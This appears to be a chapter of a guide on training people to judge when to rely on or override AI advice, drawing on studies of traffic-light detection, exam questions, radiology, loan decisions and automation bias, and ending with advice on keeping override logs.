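In the traffic-light task, volunteers decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. An object-detection model gave them its answer and drew a box around any light it found. The model alone and people alone were each right about 79% of the time.

For each photograph, the researchers needed the right answer, the AI's answer and the answer of a person working alone. They also needed to know whether a person who saw the AI's answer would use it, because this shows what people do before any training. They collected these data from 25 volunteers on 400 photographs, then trained statistical models to estimate how people would have responded to the rest, so most of the human answers used to create the lessons were estimates. The researchers also needed photographs that the AI hadn't been trained on, because a system does better on its training data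 than on new photographs.

The software then uses a separate model to turn each photograph into a long list of numbers. These act as coordinates, placing photographs with similar content close together. Each group, which Mozannar and colleagues call a region, contains every photograph within a certain distance of a central point. A photograph's position also depends on the AI's answer, so a region can be limited to night scenes in which the AI found no light. The software adjusts the centre, the distance and the weight of each feature until it finds the region where a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would most improve people's decisions.

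The researchers require a region to be large enough to matter but small enough to be meaningful. In one set of tests, each region had to hold between 1% and 20% of all cases. The same rule must also be best for most of the cases in the region (at least 80% in those tests), and it must improve on people's existing habits.

An operator's habits matter because a true rule is useless to her if she already follows it. Suppose the loan officer disagrees with the AI about 50 self-employed applicants and is right about 40 of them. If she overrides the AI on a random half, she gets 25 right: 20 of the 25 where she overrides it and 5 of the 25 where she accepts its answer. A rule to keep her own view on self-employed applicants would raise this to 40, a gain of 15. If she already overrides the AI on all 50, teaching her the rule gains nothing.

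The software adds regions one at a time. After each one, it recalculates what people would do if they had learned the rules so far, then looks for the region that would improve on that most. This avoids teaching the same lesson twice under different names.

If an AI made errors equally often in all of 100 groups, a standard statistical test would still flag about five of them as unusual by chance. Mozannar and colleagues say they didn't correct for this when they listed kinds of photograph on which the AI did better or worse than average. Trainers should check a pattern on a second set of cases before they teach it, as they would with an operator's record.

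### Putting a group into words

An operator can't use a region until someone describes it, and learners often can't describe one themselves. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants saw examples of where a simulated AI did well or badly and wrote their own descriptions. Only half of the participants wrote accurate ones, and they made significantly better decisions than the rest.

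To automate the job, the researchers gave a language model captions of 15 photographs from inside a region and five from outside it, and asked for a short summary that distinguished the two groups. The software then searched for the photograph outside the region that best fitted the summary, and the one inside that fitted it worst. It added both to the examples, asked for a new summary and repeated the process.

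One region consisted of empty highways at night. The first summary mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions seldom mention what isn't there. The search then found a busy city street at night, which fitted the summary fairly well but was outside the region. After two rounds, the summary specified an uncongested highway. A human trainer can work the same way, writing a description, looking for counterexamples and revising it.

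The descriptions in the actual lessons were much vaguer, partly because the researchers used an earlier version of their instructions to the language model. The description of one region, "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", fits almost any photograph of a road.

### The lessons and their results

Everyone in the experiment first received a card showing how accurate people and the AI were on average, and how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of photograph. Some of these figures were hard to use. The AI was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights and on 86% of those with none, but someone trying to find out whether there is a light can't know which kind she is looking at. A failure pattern helps an operator only if it depends on something she can see before she knows the answer. A trainer could still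 use the card to teach people to be more suspicious of the AI's "no" than of its "yes", because it missed lights more often than it reported lights that weren't there.

The people who took the lessons then worked through ten regions. For each one, they judged a photograph, with the AI's answer on screen and a button to adopt it. They learned at once whether they and the AI had been right. The software then identified the larger group the photograph belonged to and showed its description, its rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI within it, and a gallery of other examples. At the end, they repeated every lesson they had got wrong.

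The second task used multiple-choice exam questions on 14 subjects, from marketing to anatomy, with answers and one-sentence explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. In both tasks, the relevant rule appeared on screen during the test for some participants who had taken the lessons and some who had not.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
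| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons, rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, no lessons, rules on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

In the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, enough for people working with the AI to outperform either people or the AI alone. The trained group took 5.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 7.8 for the untrained group, and used the button to adopt the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5%. With about 50 people in each group, the accuracy gain is only just statistically significant.

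It is less clear which part of the lesson helped. Another group scored 80.4% after simpler lessons, which used regions found by a different method and gave feedback on each photograph but no descriptions. The 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could be due to chance. The descriptions were vague, so people may have learned more from the photographs and feedback than from the text.

Showing the rules during the test didn't help people who had already had the lessons. People given both the lessons and the rules adopted the AI's answer on 66.5% of photographs, far more than any other group. They were also less accurate than people who had only the lessons, though this difference could also be due to chance. On exam questions, people who saw the rules without any lessons did about five points worse than people who had neither, and took six seconds longer per question. A rule on the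 screen is another piece of advice the operator has to weigh, and it can also be wrong.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the exam lessons had no measurable effect. The AI's errors might have been too scattered to form patterns, the software might have described the patterns badly, or final accuracy might have been the wrong measure.

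They use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the AI's errors that fall among the cases fitting the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in those cases divided by the number of right ones. Suppose a lender's AI makes 100 errors on 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those errors fall among the 60 applicants who have been self-employed for less than a year. Coverage is 30/100, or 30%. The AI was right about the other 30 people in this group, so the error ratio is 30/30, or 1.

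| Group | Cases | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed for less than a year | 60 | 30 | 30% | 30/30 = 1 |
| Recently returned from abroad | 4 | 3 | 3% | 3/1 = 3 |
| Under 40 | 500 | 60 | 60% | 60/440 = 0.14 |

The lender should teach the pattern about new businesses. The AI was wrong about three of the four people back from abroad, but such people are so rare that an officer will seldom use the lesson, and four cases could easily be a fluke. Most of the errors involve people under 40, but the AI is right about 88% of that age group, so a warning about them would mainly make officers reject good advice.

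Coverage and error ratio don't account for the operator's own ability. If the officer, working alone, would be right about 42 of the 60 new businesses, ignoring the AI on that group would raise overall accuracy from the AI's 90.0% to 91.2%. If she would be right about only 27, the same rule would lower it to 89.7%, even though the AI really is weak on that group. A trainer can use coverage and error ratio to find possible areas for a rule, then judge whether the rule will help from the gain that Mozannar and colleagues calculate, which takes into account both people's ability and what they already do.

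Stringham and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5-turbo's exam answers by subject. They counted a subject as a pattern worth teaching if the AI got at least one question in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). Every maths subject qualified, as did two health subjects that together covered 36.7% of the errors on health questions. A shortage of patterns therefore doesn't explain why the lessons failed.

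They then tested how well software could find and describe patterns they already knew about, and had another AI model grade each description from 1 to 5. Mozannar and colleagues' method scored between 2.4 and 3.1, depending on the system and the subject. A much simpler method, which showed a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. For abstract algebra, the simple method named topics such as eigenvectors and cyclic groups, while Mozannar and colleagues' method produced a phrase about complex mathematical problem-solving, from which an operator would learn little more than that the questions involved hard maths.

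Bad descriptions may have contributed to the failure but are unlikely to be the main cause. The descriptions in the exam lessons, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", were clearer than those in the traffic-light lessons because the software had the subject names to work with. Yet only the traffic-light lessons came with a gain.

A better explanation is that people had little to contribute. On their own they answered 52.8% of the exam questions correctly, about 20 percentage points below the AI. Someone who learns that the AI is weak at statistics may still do best to take its answer if she is weaker at it herself. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations often included a statement that it couldn't answer, so people could tell when to ignore it without any lesson.

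### Predicting errors

For this reason, Stringham and colleagues argue that a test of the lessons should measure whether people can predict the AI's errors, not whether they get the answer right. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, with "uncertain" as a third option. Participants then learned the descriptions from the original exam lessons and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time.

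The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because no comparison group took the test twice without the lessons. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, since most people recruited online for a pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task.

The scoring also favours the second attempt. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the taught patterns, and the correct answer to these was apparently "uncertain". Participants had little reason to give that answer before the lessons, when they had no patterns to compare the questions with. Accuracy on these five questions rose from 0% to 63%, which alone would add about 16 points to the average score. The average gain was 20 points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among those with it, so most of it may have come from these questions.

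It is worth measuring how well operators predict the AI's errors, as well as joint accuracy, because poor results on the two measures need different remedies. If operators can't tell where the AI will fail, the lessons need work. If they can tell but their decisions don't improve, they may lack the skill or time to do better than the AI on those cases, in which case the organisation should send them to someone else.

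### Fewer patterns in better systems

Stringham and colleagues also looked for patterns in the answers of several models to 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill that each problem tests. GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned that single pattern perfectly would still meet almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors without warning. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the largest had four such groups and the two smaller ones had seven each. (These counts leave out one type of problem with 0% accuracy, which would have been the easiest of all to teach.)

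All of these models are now old. As models become more accurate, their failure patterns become harder to find and less useful to teach. A system that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, which is enough to search for patterns. One that is right 99% of the time makes only ten, so trainers need 10,000 cases to collect 100 errors. If a pattern covers 30% of the errors, an operator who learns it could correct at most 30 decisions per 1,000 with the first system, but only three with the second.

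The threshold may also have to change. An error ratio of 0.5 means an error rate of 33%, about three times the average for a system that is 90% accurate and 33 times the average for one that is 99% accurate. Few groups will be that far above the average. Stringham and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with the people affected, and note that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may well justify a warning in medical diagnosis.

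Failure patterns caused by missing information are likely to last longer than those caused by a lack of ability. A better model will make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it still can't use what an applicant said in an interview if it has no record of the interview. As systems improve, trainers should probably spend more of the course on the information the AI doesn't receive. They also have to search for failure patterns again whenever a vendor updates the system, because the old ones may no longer hold.

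### Practising on planted errors

Operators of a reliable system see so few of its errors that they can't learn much from ordinary work about where it fails. Trainers can therefore plant errors in its output. The Pakistani physician trial used planted errors to test doctors, but such errors can also be used for teaching, provided that learners find out about them afterwards.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had experienced an automated aid's failures with people who had only been warned about them. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during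 training, and the experimenter went through their records with them so that they noticed.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault until the system reached a dangerous state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap narrowed to 22.2% versus 18.2%. One failure during the test had apparently taught the first group what the others had learned in training, but in a hospital or a cockpit that first failure can be fatal.

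The benefit was limited to the kind of error the students had practised on. For the last fault in the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. People later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely when no alarm was sounding. A course on a screening system that can both miss tumours and flag healthy tissue therefore has to include both errors.

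In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses in a similar simulation. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid made another one at the end, 4.5% of this group followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who hadn't seen the aid fail. Whether five or 20 correct diagnoses came before the final error made no measurable difference, so the effect of the early failure lasted at least two hours. The early failure also led people to check slightly more of the relevant data, 97.4% against 92.0%, without taking measurably longer.

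Checking the data didn't always prevent mistakes. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the data they needed to recognise the error, but four of those five couldn't properly report what they had looked at. Training could address this by asking operators not only to open the right file but also to write down what the evidence shows before they accept or reject the advice.

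These results seem to conflict with the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are as prone to it as novices. The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some of the trained students still missed errors. They also tested students within hours of the planted failure, so they don't show whether one bad diagnosis on a training day would keep a nurse alert six months later.

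Airport software inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-ray scans of real bags, and tells the screener afterwards that the threat wasn't real. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise never find out whether she would notice one. The images test how well the screener spots threats herself, not how well she judges an AI's advice, but a hospital could adapt the method by occasionally showing a radiologist a false "normal" tag on a scan with a known tumour. It would have to use old scans, or reveal the error before anyone acted on it, so that no patient went untreated.

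Operators can also practise good habits without any planted errors. *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gathered evidence about ships' movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both, but still performed better than they had without the aid. Some of that improvement may have come from having the aid, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the training than for letting people keep some freedom afterwards.

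### Training without an answer key

In some jobs the AI predicts something different from what the operator has to decide, so nobody can simply mark its advice right or wrong. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a child-welfare agency where workers who screened reports of maltreatment were mainly concerned with a child's short-term safety. Their software predicted much longer-term outcomes that are only indirectly related to harm, so an accurate score could still be a poor guide to whether a child was safe that week. The workers also had little or no chance to learn how the tool worked.

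In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) report a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening child-welfare cases with an AI's predictions beside them. The novices' disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written explanations show that they used the story of each case, which the AI didn't have, to decide when to rely on its prediction.

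The result suggests that people can quickly learn to look for private information. It doesn't show that their decisions improved, since imitating experienced workers only helps if those workers are right. They may not be, given that experience didn't distinguish the bail judges who beat the algorithm from those who didn't. An agency that uses this kind of training should at least ask learners to name the fact behind each disagreement, then check whether facts of that kind are relevant to children's safety.

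### When practice teaches the wrong lesson

Learners may apply a pattern too widely. In Stringham and colleagues' study, participants learned that the AI was good at sociology, and many seem to have wrongly assumed that it was also good at questions about moral scenarios. They predicted that it would fail on such questions 16 times before the lessons but only three times afterwards, and their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. Participants also apparently applied a warning about quantitative questions to machine learning, where they then trusted the AI too little and their accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

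Near misses, cases that resemble the group but fall outside it, should help with this. If the AI fails on people who have been self-employed for less than a year, the practice set should include self-employed people with ten years of accounts and employees who have just changed jobs. The trainer can reuse the counterexamples found while writing the description. Operators also need to be able to answer "no pattern applies", or they will fit every case to a pattern they know.

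The number of errors in the practice set also affects how much people use the AI later. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

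People were right to bid less for a tool that seemed to fail more often. But practice can mislead them if the trainer sets an error rate far higher than the real system's. Suppose half of the AI's answers in a practice set are wrong, and an officer learns to reject 80% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 20% of the right ones. On yes-or-no questions, this makes her right 80% of the time, compared with the AI's 50%, and she passes the course. At work, the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. If she rejects its advice at the same rates, she corrects 80 of its 100 errors but overturns 180 correct answers. Their joint accuracy is 80%, ten percentage points lower than the AI's alone.

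An operator can tell good advice from bad equally well in training and at work, but at work she needs much stronger evidence before she overrides the AI. A practice set full of errors quickly shows operators what failures look like. Before the course ends, trainers should say which errors they planted, give the system's real error rate, and have operators practise on a set with a realistic mix of good and bad advice. The final test should use the same mix and have enough cases to include more than a handful of errors.

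## Deciding a disagreement as it happens

An operator who has learned where a system fails still has to settle each disagreement as it comes, usually with other work waiting. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on conflict between people and AI, reports that people commonly ignore the machine and rely on their own judgement. An operator with this habit loses the benefit of correct advice and learns nothing about how to work with the system. The procedure below is an alternative that draws on several studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.

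1. Record a first judgement, and the main reasons for it, before looking at the AI's answer.
2. Look at the AI's answer and any evidence that comes with it.
3. Find out whether the disagreement is about the facts, how much each fact matters, or the goal.
4. Ask what the operator knows that the AI doesn't, and what the AI has used that she hasn't.
5. Override the AI, defer to it, or escalate the case to someone else.

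The third step matters because different kinds of disagreement need different remedies.

| Disagreement about | Example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The AI's data show no income since March, but the applicant has brought recent payslips. | Check the payslips, correct the data and run the AI again. |
| Weighting | Both the officer and the AI have taken account of two recent job changes, but she thinks they matter more. | Look at who was right in similar disagreements. |
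| Goal | The AI predicts whether he will repay in the first year, but the loan lasts five. | Ask a manager what the decision should aim at. |

An operator has the best case for an override when the AI has a fact wrong. Her case is much weaker when she and the AI have the same facts, because the AI may have learned from thousands of cases how much each fact matters. If her goal differs from the AI's, the AI's accuracy record doesn't help settle the disagreement, because it measures how well the AI answers a different question.

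### How strong new evidence must be

In the baseline example, the loan officer and the AI disagree about 220 applicants. The AI is right in 160 of these cases and the officer in 60. If she knows nothing else about a disagreement, the odds are 2.67 to 1 that the AI is right, and her chance of being right is 27%. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, she needs new evidence that favours her by more than 2.67 to 1 before she overrides the AI.

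Evidence favours her by 4 to 1 if she is four times as likely to find it when she is right as when the AI is right. Suppose she phones the applicant's employer after every disagreement. The call supports her view in 24 of the 60 cases where she is right (40%) and in 16 of the 160 where the AI is right (10%). She is therefore right in 24 of the 40 cases where the call supports her, or 60%. The same calculation in odds is:

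new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence = (60/160) × 4 = 1.5 to 1

When the call doesn't support her, she is right in only 36 of 180 cases, or 20%, and should follow the AI.

If she overrides the AI only when the call supports her, she and the AI together make 900 + 24 − 16 = 908 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 890 for her before training. But at five minutes each, the 220 calls take over 18 hours and add only eight correct decisions to the AI's total. Before making any check, she should ask whether the result could change her decision. If the result could favour her by at most 2 to 1, she would have at best a 43% chance of being right, so the check isn't worth making on its own.

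Unequal costs change the threshold. The officer multiplies 2.67 by the cost of a wrong override and divides the result by the cost of wrongly following the AI. If a default costs five times as much as a lost customer, she needs evidence of more than 13.3 to 1 to approve someone the AI would reject. To reject someone the AI would approve, the threshold is 0.53 to 1, so she can override the AI without new evidence. This assumes she is right equally often in both kinds of disagreement, which the lender should check.

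A record for a narrower group of cases gives her a better starting point. If she is right in 40 of her 50 disagreements about self-employed applicants, as in the earlier example, the odds in those cases are 4 to 1 in her favour before she makes any calls. For the other 170 disagreements, the odds are 7.5 to 1 against her.

### Why the same evidence must not count twice

The officer read each file before making her first judgement, so her record of 60 right and 160 wrong already reflects what she found in them. Suppose she wanted to reject an applicant because he had missed three payments. After seeing the AI's answer, she looks at the missed payments again and treats them as new evidence worth 4 to 1. Her apparent chance of being right rises from 27% to 60%, although she has learned nothing. Writing down her reasons in the first step guards against this, because she can then see which evidence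 she has already used and avoid counting it again.

People can also count evidence twice when they combine their own view with the AI's, since both may rest on the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error of someone who ignores this overlap:

1/T + 2λτ/T²

Here τ is the precision of the AI's evidence, meaning how narrowly it pins down the answer. T is the combined precision of background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence, and λ measures the overlap. Suppose the precisions of background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence are 1, 2 and 6, respectively. The AI alone has an expected error of 1/7, or 0.143. A person using its advice reduces this to 0.111 if there is no overlap, but with an overlap of 0.3 the person's expected error is 0.156, higher than the AI's alone.

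The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made this mistake and also gave the AI too little weight, which is why its advice did not help them on average. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 participants, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. Its advice moved the participants' estimates of the probability of disease about 18% closer to its own. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, so a lack of basic instruction is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

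Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own reading and to the AI's prediction, where 1 is the correct weight. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26. They therefore treated an AI prediction that by itself supported odds of 10 to 1 as if it supported odds of about 1.8 to 1.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her information and the AI's can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a disease and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. That alone is a reason for more concern. But if the radiologist has already seen a shadow on the X-ray and put the chance at 60%, she should probably lower her estimate, because the AI gave only 30% for an image with the same shadow. Raising it instead would be the kind of mistake that could explain why the AI's advice sometimes made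 the radiologists worse. Underweighting the advice can't explain that, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves.

In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, though correct reasoning would have lowered them on average. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence would have pushed the estimate the wrong way. The advice helped when the AI confidently ruled out a disease and did harm when it was uncertain. An operator should therefore ask whether the AI's estimate is higher or lower than she would expect from the evidence they share. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether training could teach this.

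### How three radiology departments handled the AI's opinion

An operator who makes a first judgement may still not think about the AI's answer. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments' AI tools had performed well in published tests but gave no reasons for their answers. The radiologists formed their own opinion first, then looked at the AI's, which usually differed. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the AI's opinion in their final decision.

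When the AI flagged a spot on a lung scan that a radiologist hadn't marked, she enlarged the area, moved through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist examined three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking of the AI's result against the scan "AI interrogation", although the tools couldn't answer questions.

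The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. The children's radiologists used AI to estimate the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. When its estimate differed from theirs, they looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds. Answers such as "11 years 8 months" puzzled them, because their textbook went up in one-year steps.

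The departments had similar attitudes to AI, so enthusiasm doesn't explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- The lung radiologists worried about missing small nodules and knew that the AI sometimes found them. The breast radiologists struggled more to decide whether a spot was dangerous, and marks on spots they had already noticed didn't help with that.
- Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each.
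- A lung scan contains many images that a radiologist can examine in different ways. A bone-age assessment relies on a single X-ray, so there was little else to check.

A manager who wants operators to question an AI should therefore give them time and something to check the answer against. The developers of the bone-age tool could have shown which parts of the X-ray most affected each answer, but the hospital's version lacked this feature. The study doesn't show that questioning the AI led to better diagnoses, because the researchers didn't have the patients' long-term outcomes.

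A manager can't tell from agreement rates whether operators are checking the AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. They measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the clots the AI flagged. Agreement was 81% among those who did it for 8% of alerts, and also among those who did it for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI, while the 45% group examined its findings closely.

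Radiologists also rejected fewer of the clots the AI flagged, down from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning it.

### Aids that make people think

Software can enforce the first step of the procedure by hiding the AI's answer until the operator has given her own. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that withholding advice or making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

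Forcing people to think doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did particularly little for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such methods may have worsened automation bias, and warns of alert fatigue, where doctors see so many alerts that they stop responding.

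Warning signals can instead direct an operator's attention to doubtful advice. After the two Pakistani trials of trained physicians, Qazi and colleagues ran a third, in which 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

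Three AI models produced the ratings by giving a confidence score for each recommendation. Qazi and colleagues registered a plan in which the light was red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice, so the ratings weren't fully independent of it.

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so physicians may have caught more errors but also rejected some correct advice. Because half the recommendations contained errors, a hospital should test the signals at a realistic error rate before adopting them.

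A signal can also alert operators to pay attention without giving them an answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at critical moments, and in others it only alerted them that the moment was critical. Both kinds of help improved their play. Seeing the best move helped more at the time, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. The alert made them slow down, and their later moves improved too.

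The alert alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, but gave weaker players less. An experienced loan officer might therefore need only a message that a case deserves another look, while a trainee may need a recommendation. Neither a message to think harder nor the five-step procedure suits a pilot seconds from a collision. An organisation has to decide in advance whether pilots should follow the system in such an emergency.

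All these aids take time, and operators may stop using them if they interrupt too often. A compulsory one-minute pause on every application would take the loan officer nearly 17 hours per 1,000 applicants. If the software recorded her judgement first and paused only when the AI disagreed, the pauses would take less than four hours. The alert in the German breast screening software works similarly. The lung radiologists thought the extra time was worthwhile because the AI sometimes found nodules they had missed. Operators who never see such a benefit will probably treat a pause as an obstacle.

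### When to ask a second person

If the officer can't settle a disagreement herself, she can ask a colleague. Suppose the colleague picks the right side in 70% of these disagreements and agrees with her. That agreement is evidence of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, in her favour, which is less than the 2.67 to 1 she needs, so she would have only a 47% chance of being right. The same agreement from a colleague who is right in 80% of disagreements would be evidence of 4 to 1 and raise her chance to 60%.

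These figures hold only if the colleague's mistakes are unrelated to hers. Two officers who had the same training and read the same file may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The colleague should therefore form a view before hearing what the officer or the AI concluded. It is even better if he can find new facts, for example by phoning the applicant.

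A colleague can explain their reasons and answer objections, unlike the AI tools that Lebovitz et al. studied. The radiologists in that study consulted each other only when they were particularly unsure, whereas the AI gave an assessment of every case. Asking a second person about every disagreement would quickly take up too much time. Asking makes most sense when a mistake would be serious, or when the colleague has a proven record or knows something relevant. A disagreement about goals should go to someone with the authority to settle it, who may not be the best forecaster.

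### When to ask several AIs

Consulting a second person may take too long, or that person may be no better able to judge the AI's plan. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) discusses this problem in military command. Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an army officer, expect AI systems to propose strategies that work but that commanders can't understand. They argue that the most creative plans will be the hardest to explain. A commander who insists on an explanation may receive a plausible but false one, or lose to an enemy who acts faster.

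Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AIs. If their answers agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if not, people investigate. Hill and Blair compare this to artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations of the aim match within a set tolerance.

The proposal depends on the AIs making different mistakes. Suppose three AIs are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. The table compares a case where their errors are unrelated with one where half of each AI's errors are on questions that all three get wrong.

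| | Unrelated errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 73.0% of questions | 85.8% of questions |
| They are wrong when they agree | 0.14% of the time (1 in 730) | 5.8% of the time (1 in 17) |

When AIs share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is much less reliable. A commander who sees them agree more often might trust them more, when he should trust them less. Using different companies' models may not solve this, because the models may have learned from much of the same text. They may also all receive the same false intelligence report. If it puts a bridge in the wrong place, three AIs can agree on a route that doesn't exist.

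Artillery crews have the same weakness if they all receive the wrong coordinates, but they can watch where the first shell lands and correct their aim. Hill and Blair also use this correction process as a model for learning from disagreements between AIs. But a disagreement between three plans doesn't show which one would work, and a commander may not be able to try part of a campaign first.

The proposal also works worst for the brilliant but baffling plans that Hill and Blair most want to use. If only one of three AIs finds such a plan, the plan goes to people who, by Hill and Blair's own argument, can't judge it. Checking for agreement is more useful for ordinary problems, where it can catch one model's mistake in seconds.

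Before an organisation relies on agreement between AIs, it can test them on past cases with known outcomes and count how often they all make the same mistake. Few such cases exist for battle plans, so it can instead put a false report into the data for an exercise and see whether any of the AIs flags it. If none does, a person should check the most important facts against a separate source before anyone acts on the plan.

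## Reviewing overrides and learning from them

When an operator overrides an AI, she seldom finds out at once whether she was right. She can learn from the case only if someone records it, follows it up and works out why she and the AI disagreed. An override log records each override, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. Hospitals have studied doctors' overrides of medication warnings for over two decades, and companies that forecast sales keep similar records. Organisations can use these records to find faults in the system as well as to judge operators. In one hospital group, override records revealed that dozens of the warnings were faulty.

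### What to record

Operators should write down their reasoning on the day, because they may remember it differently once they know the result.

| When | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | The operator's own judgement, and how sure she is as a percentage | Finding out whether the advice changed her mind |
| At the decision | The AI's answer, any confidence score, and the version of the system | Linking a fault to the version that caused it |
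| At the decision | The final decision, and the fact that mattered most | Letting a reviewer check the reason |
| Once known | The outcome and its date, or "unknown" | Finding out who was right |
| At review | The reviewer's verdict, before and after learning the outcome | Separating bad decisions from bad luck |

A useful reason includes something another person can check, such as "His employer says the contract ends in June" rather than "high risk". Recording her confidence in each override lets the operator check whether she is overconfident. If she was 80% sure of each of 40 overrides but right in only 22, she should look for stronger evidence before the next one.

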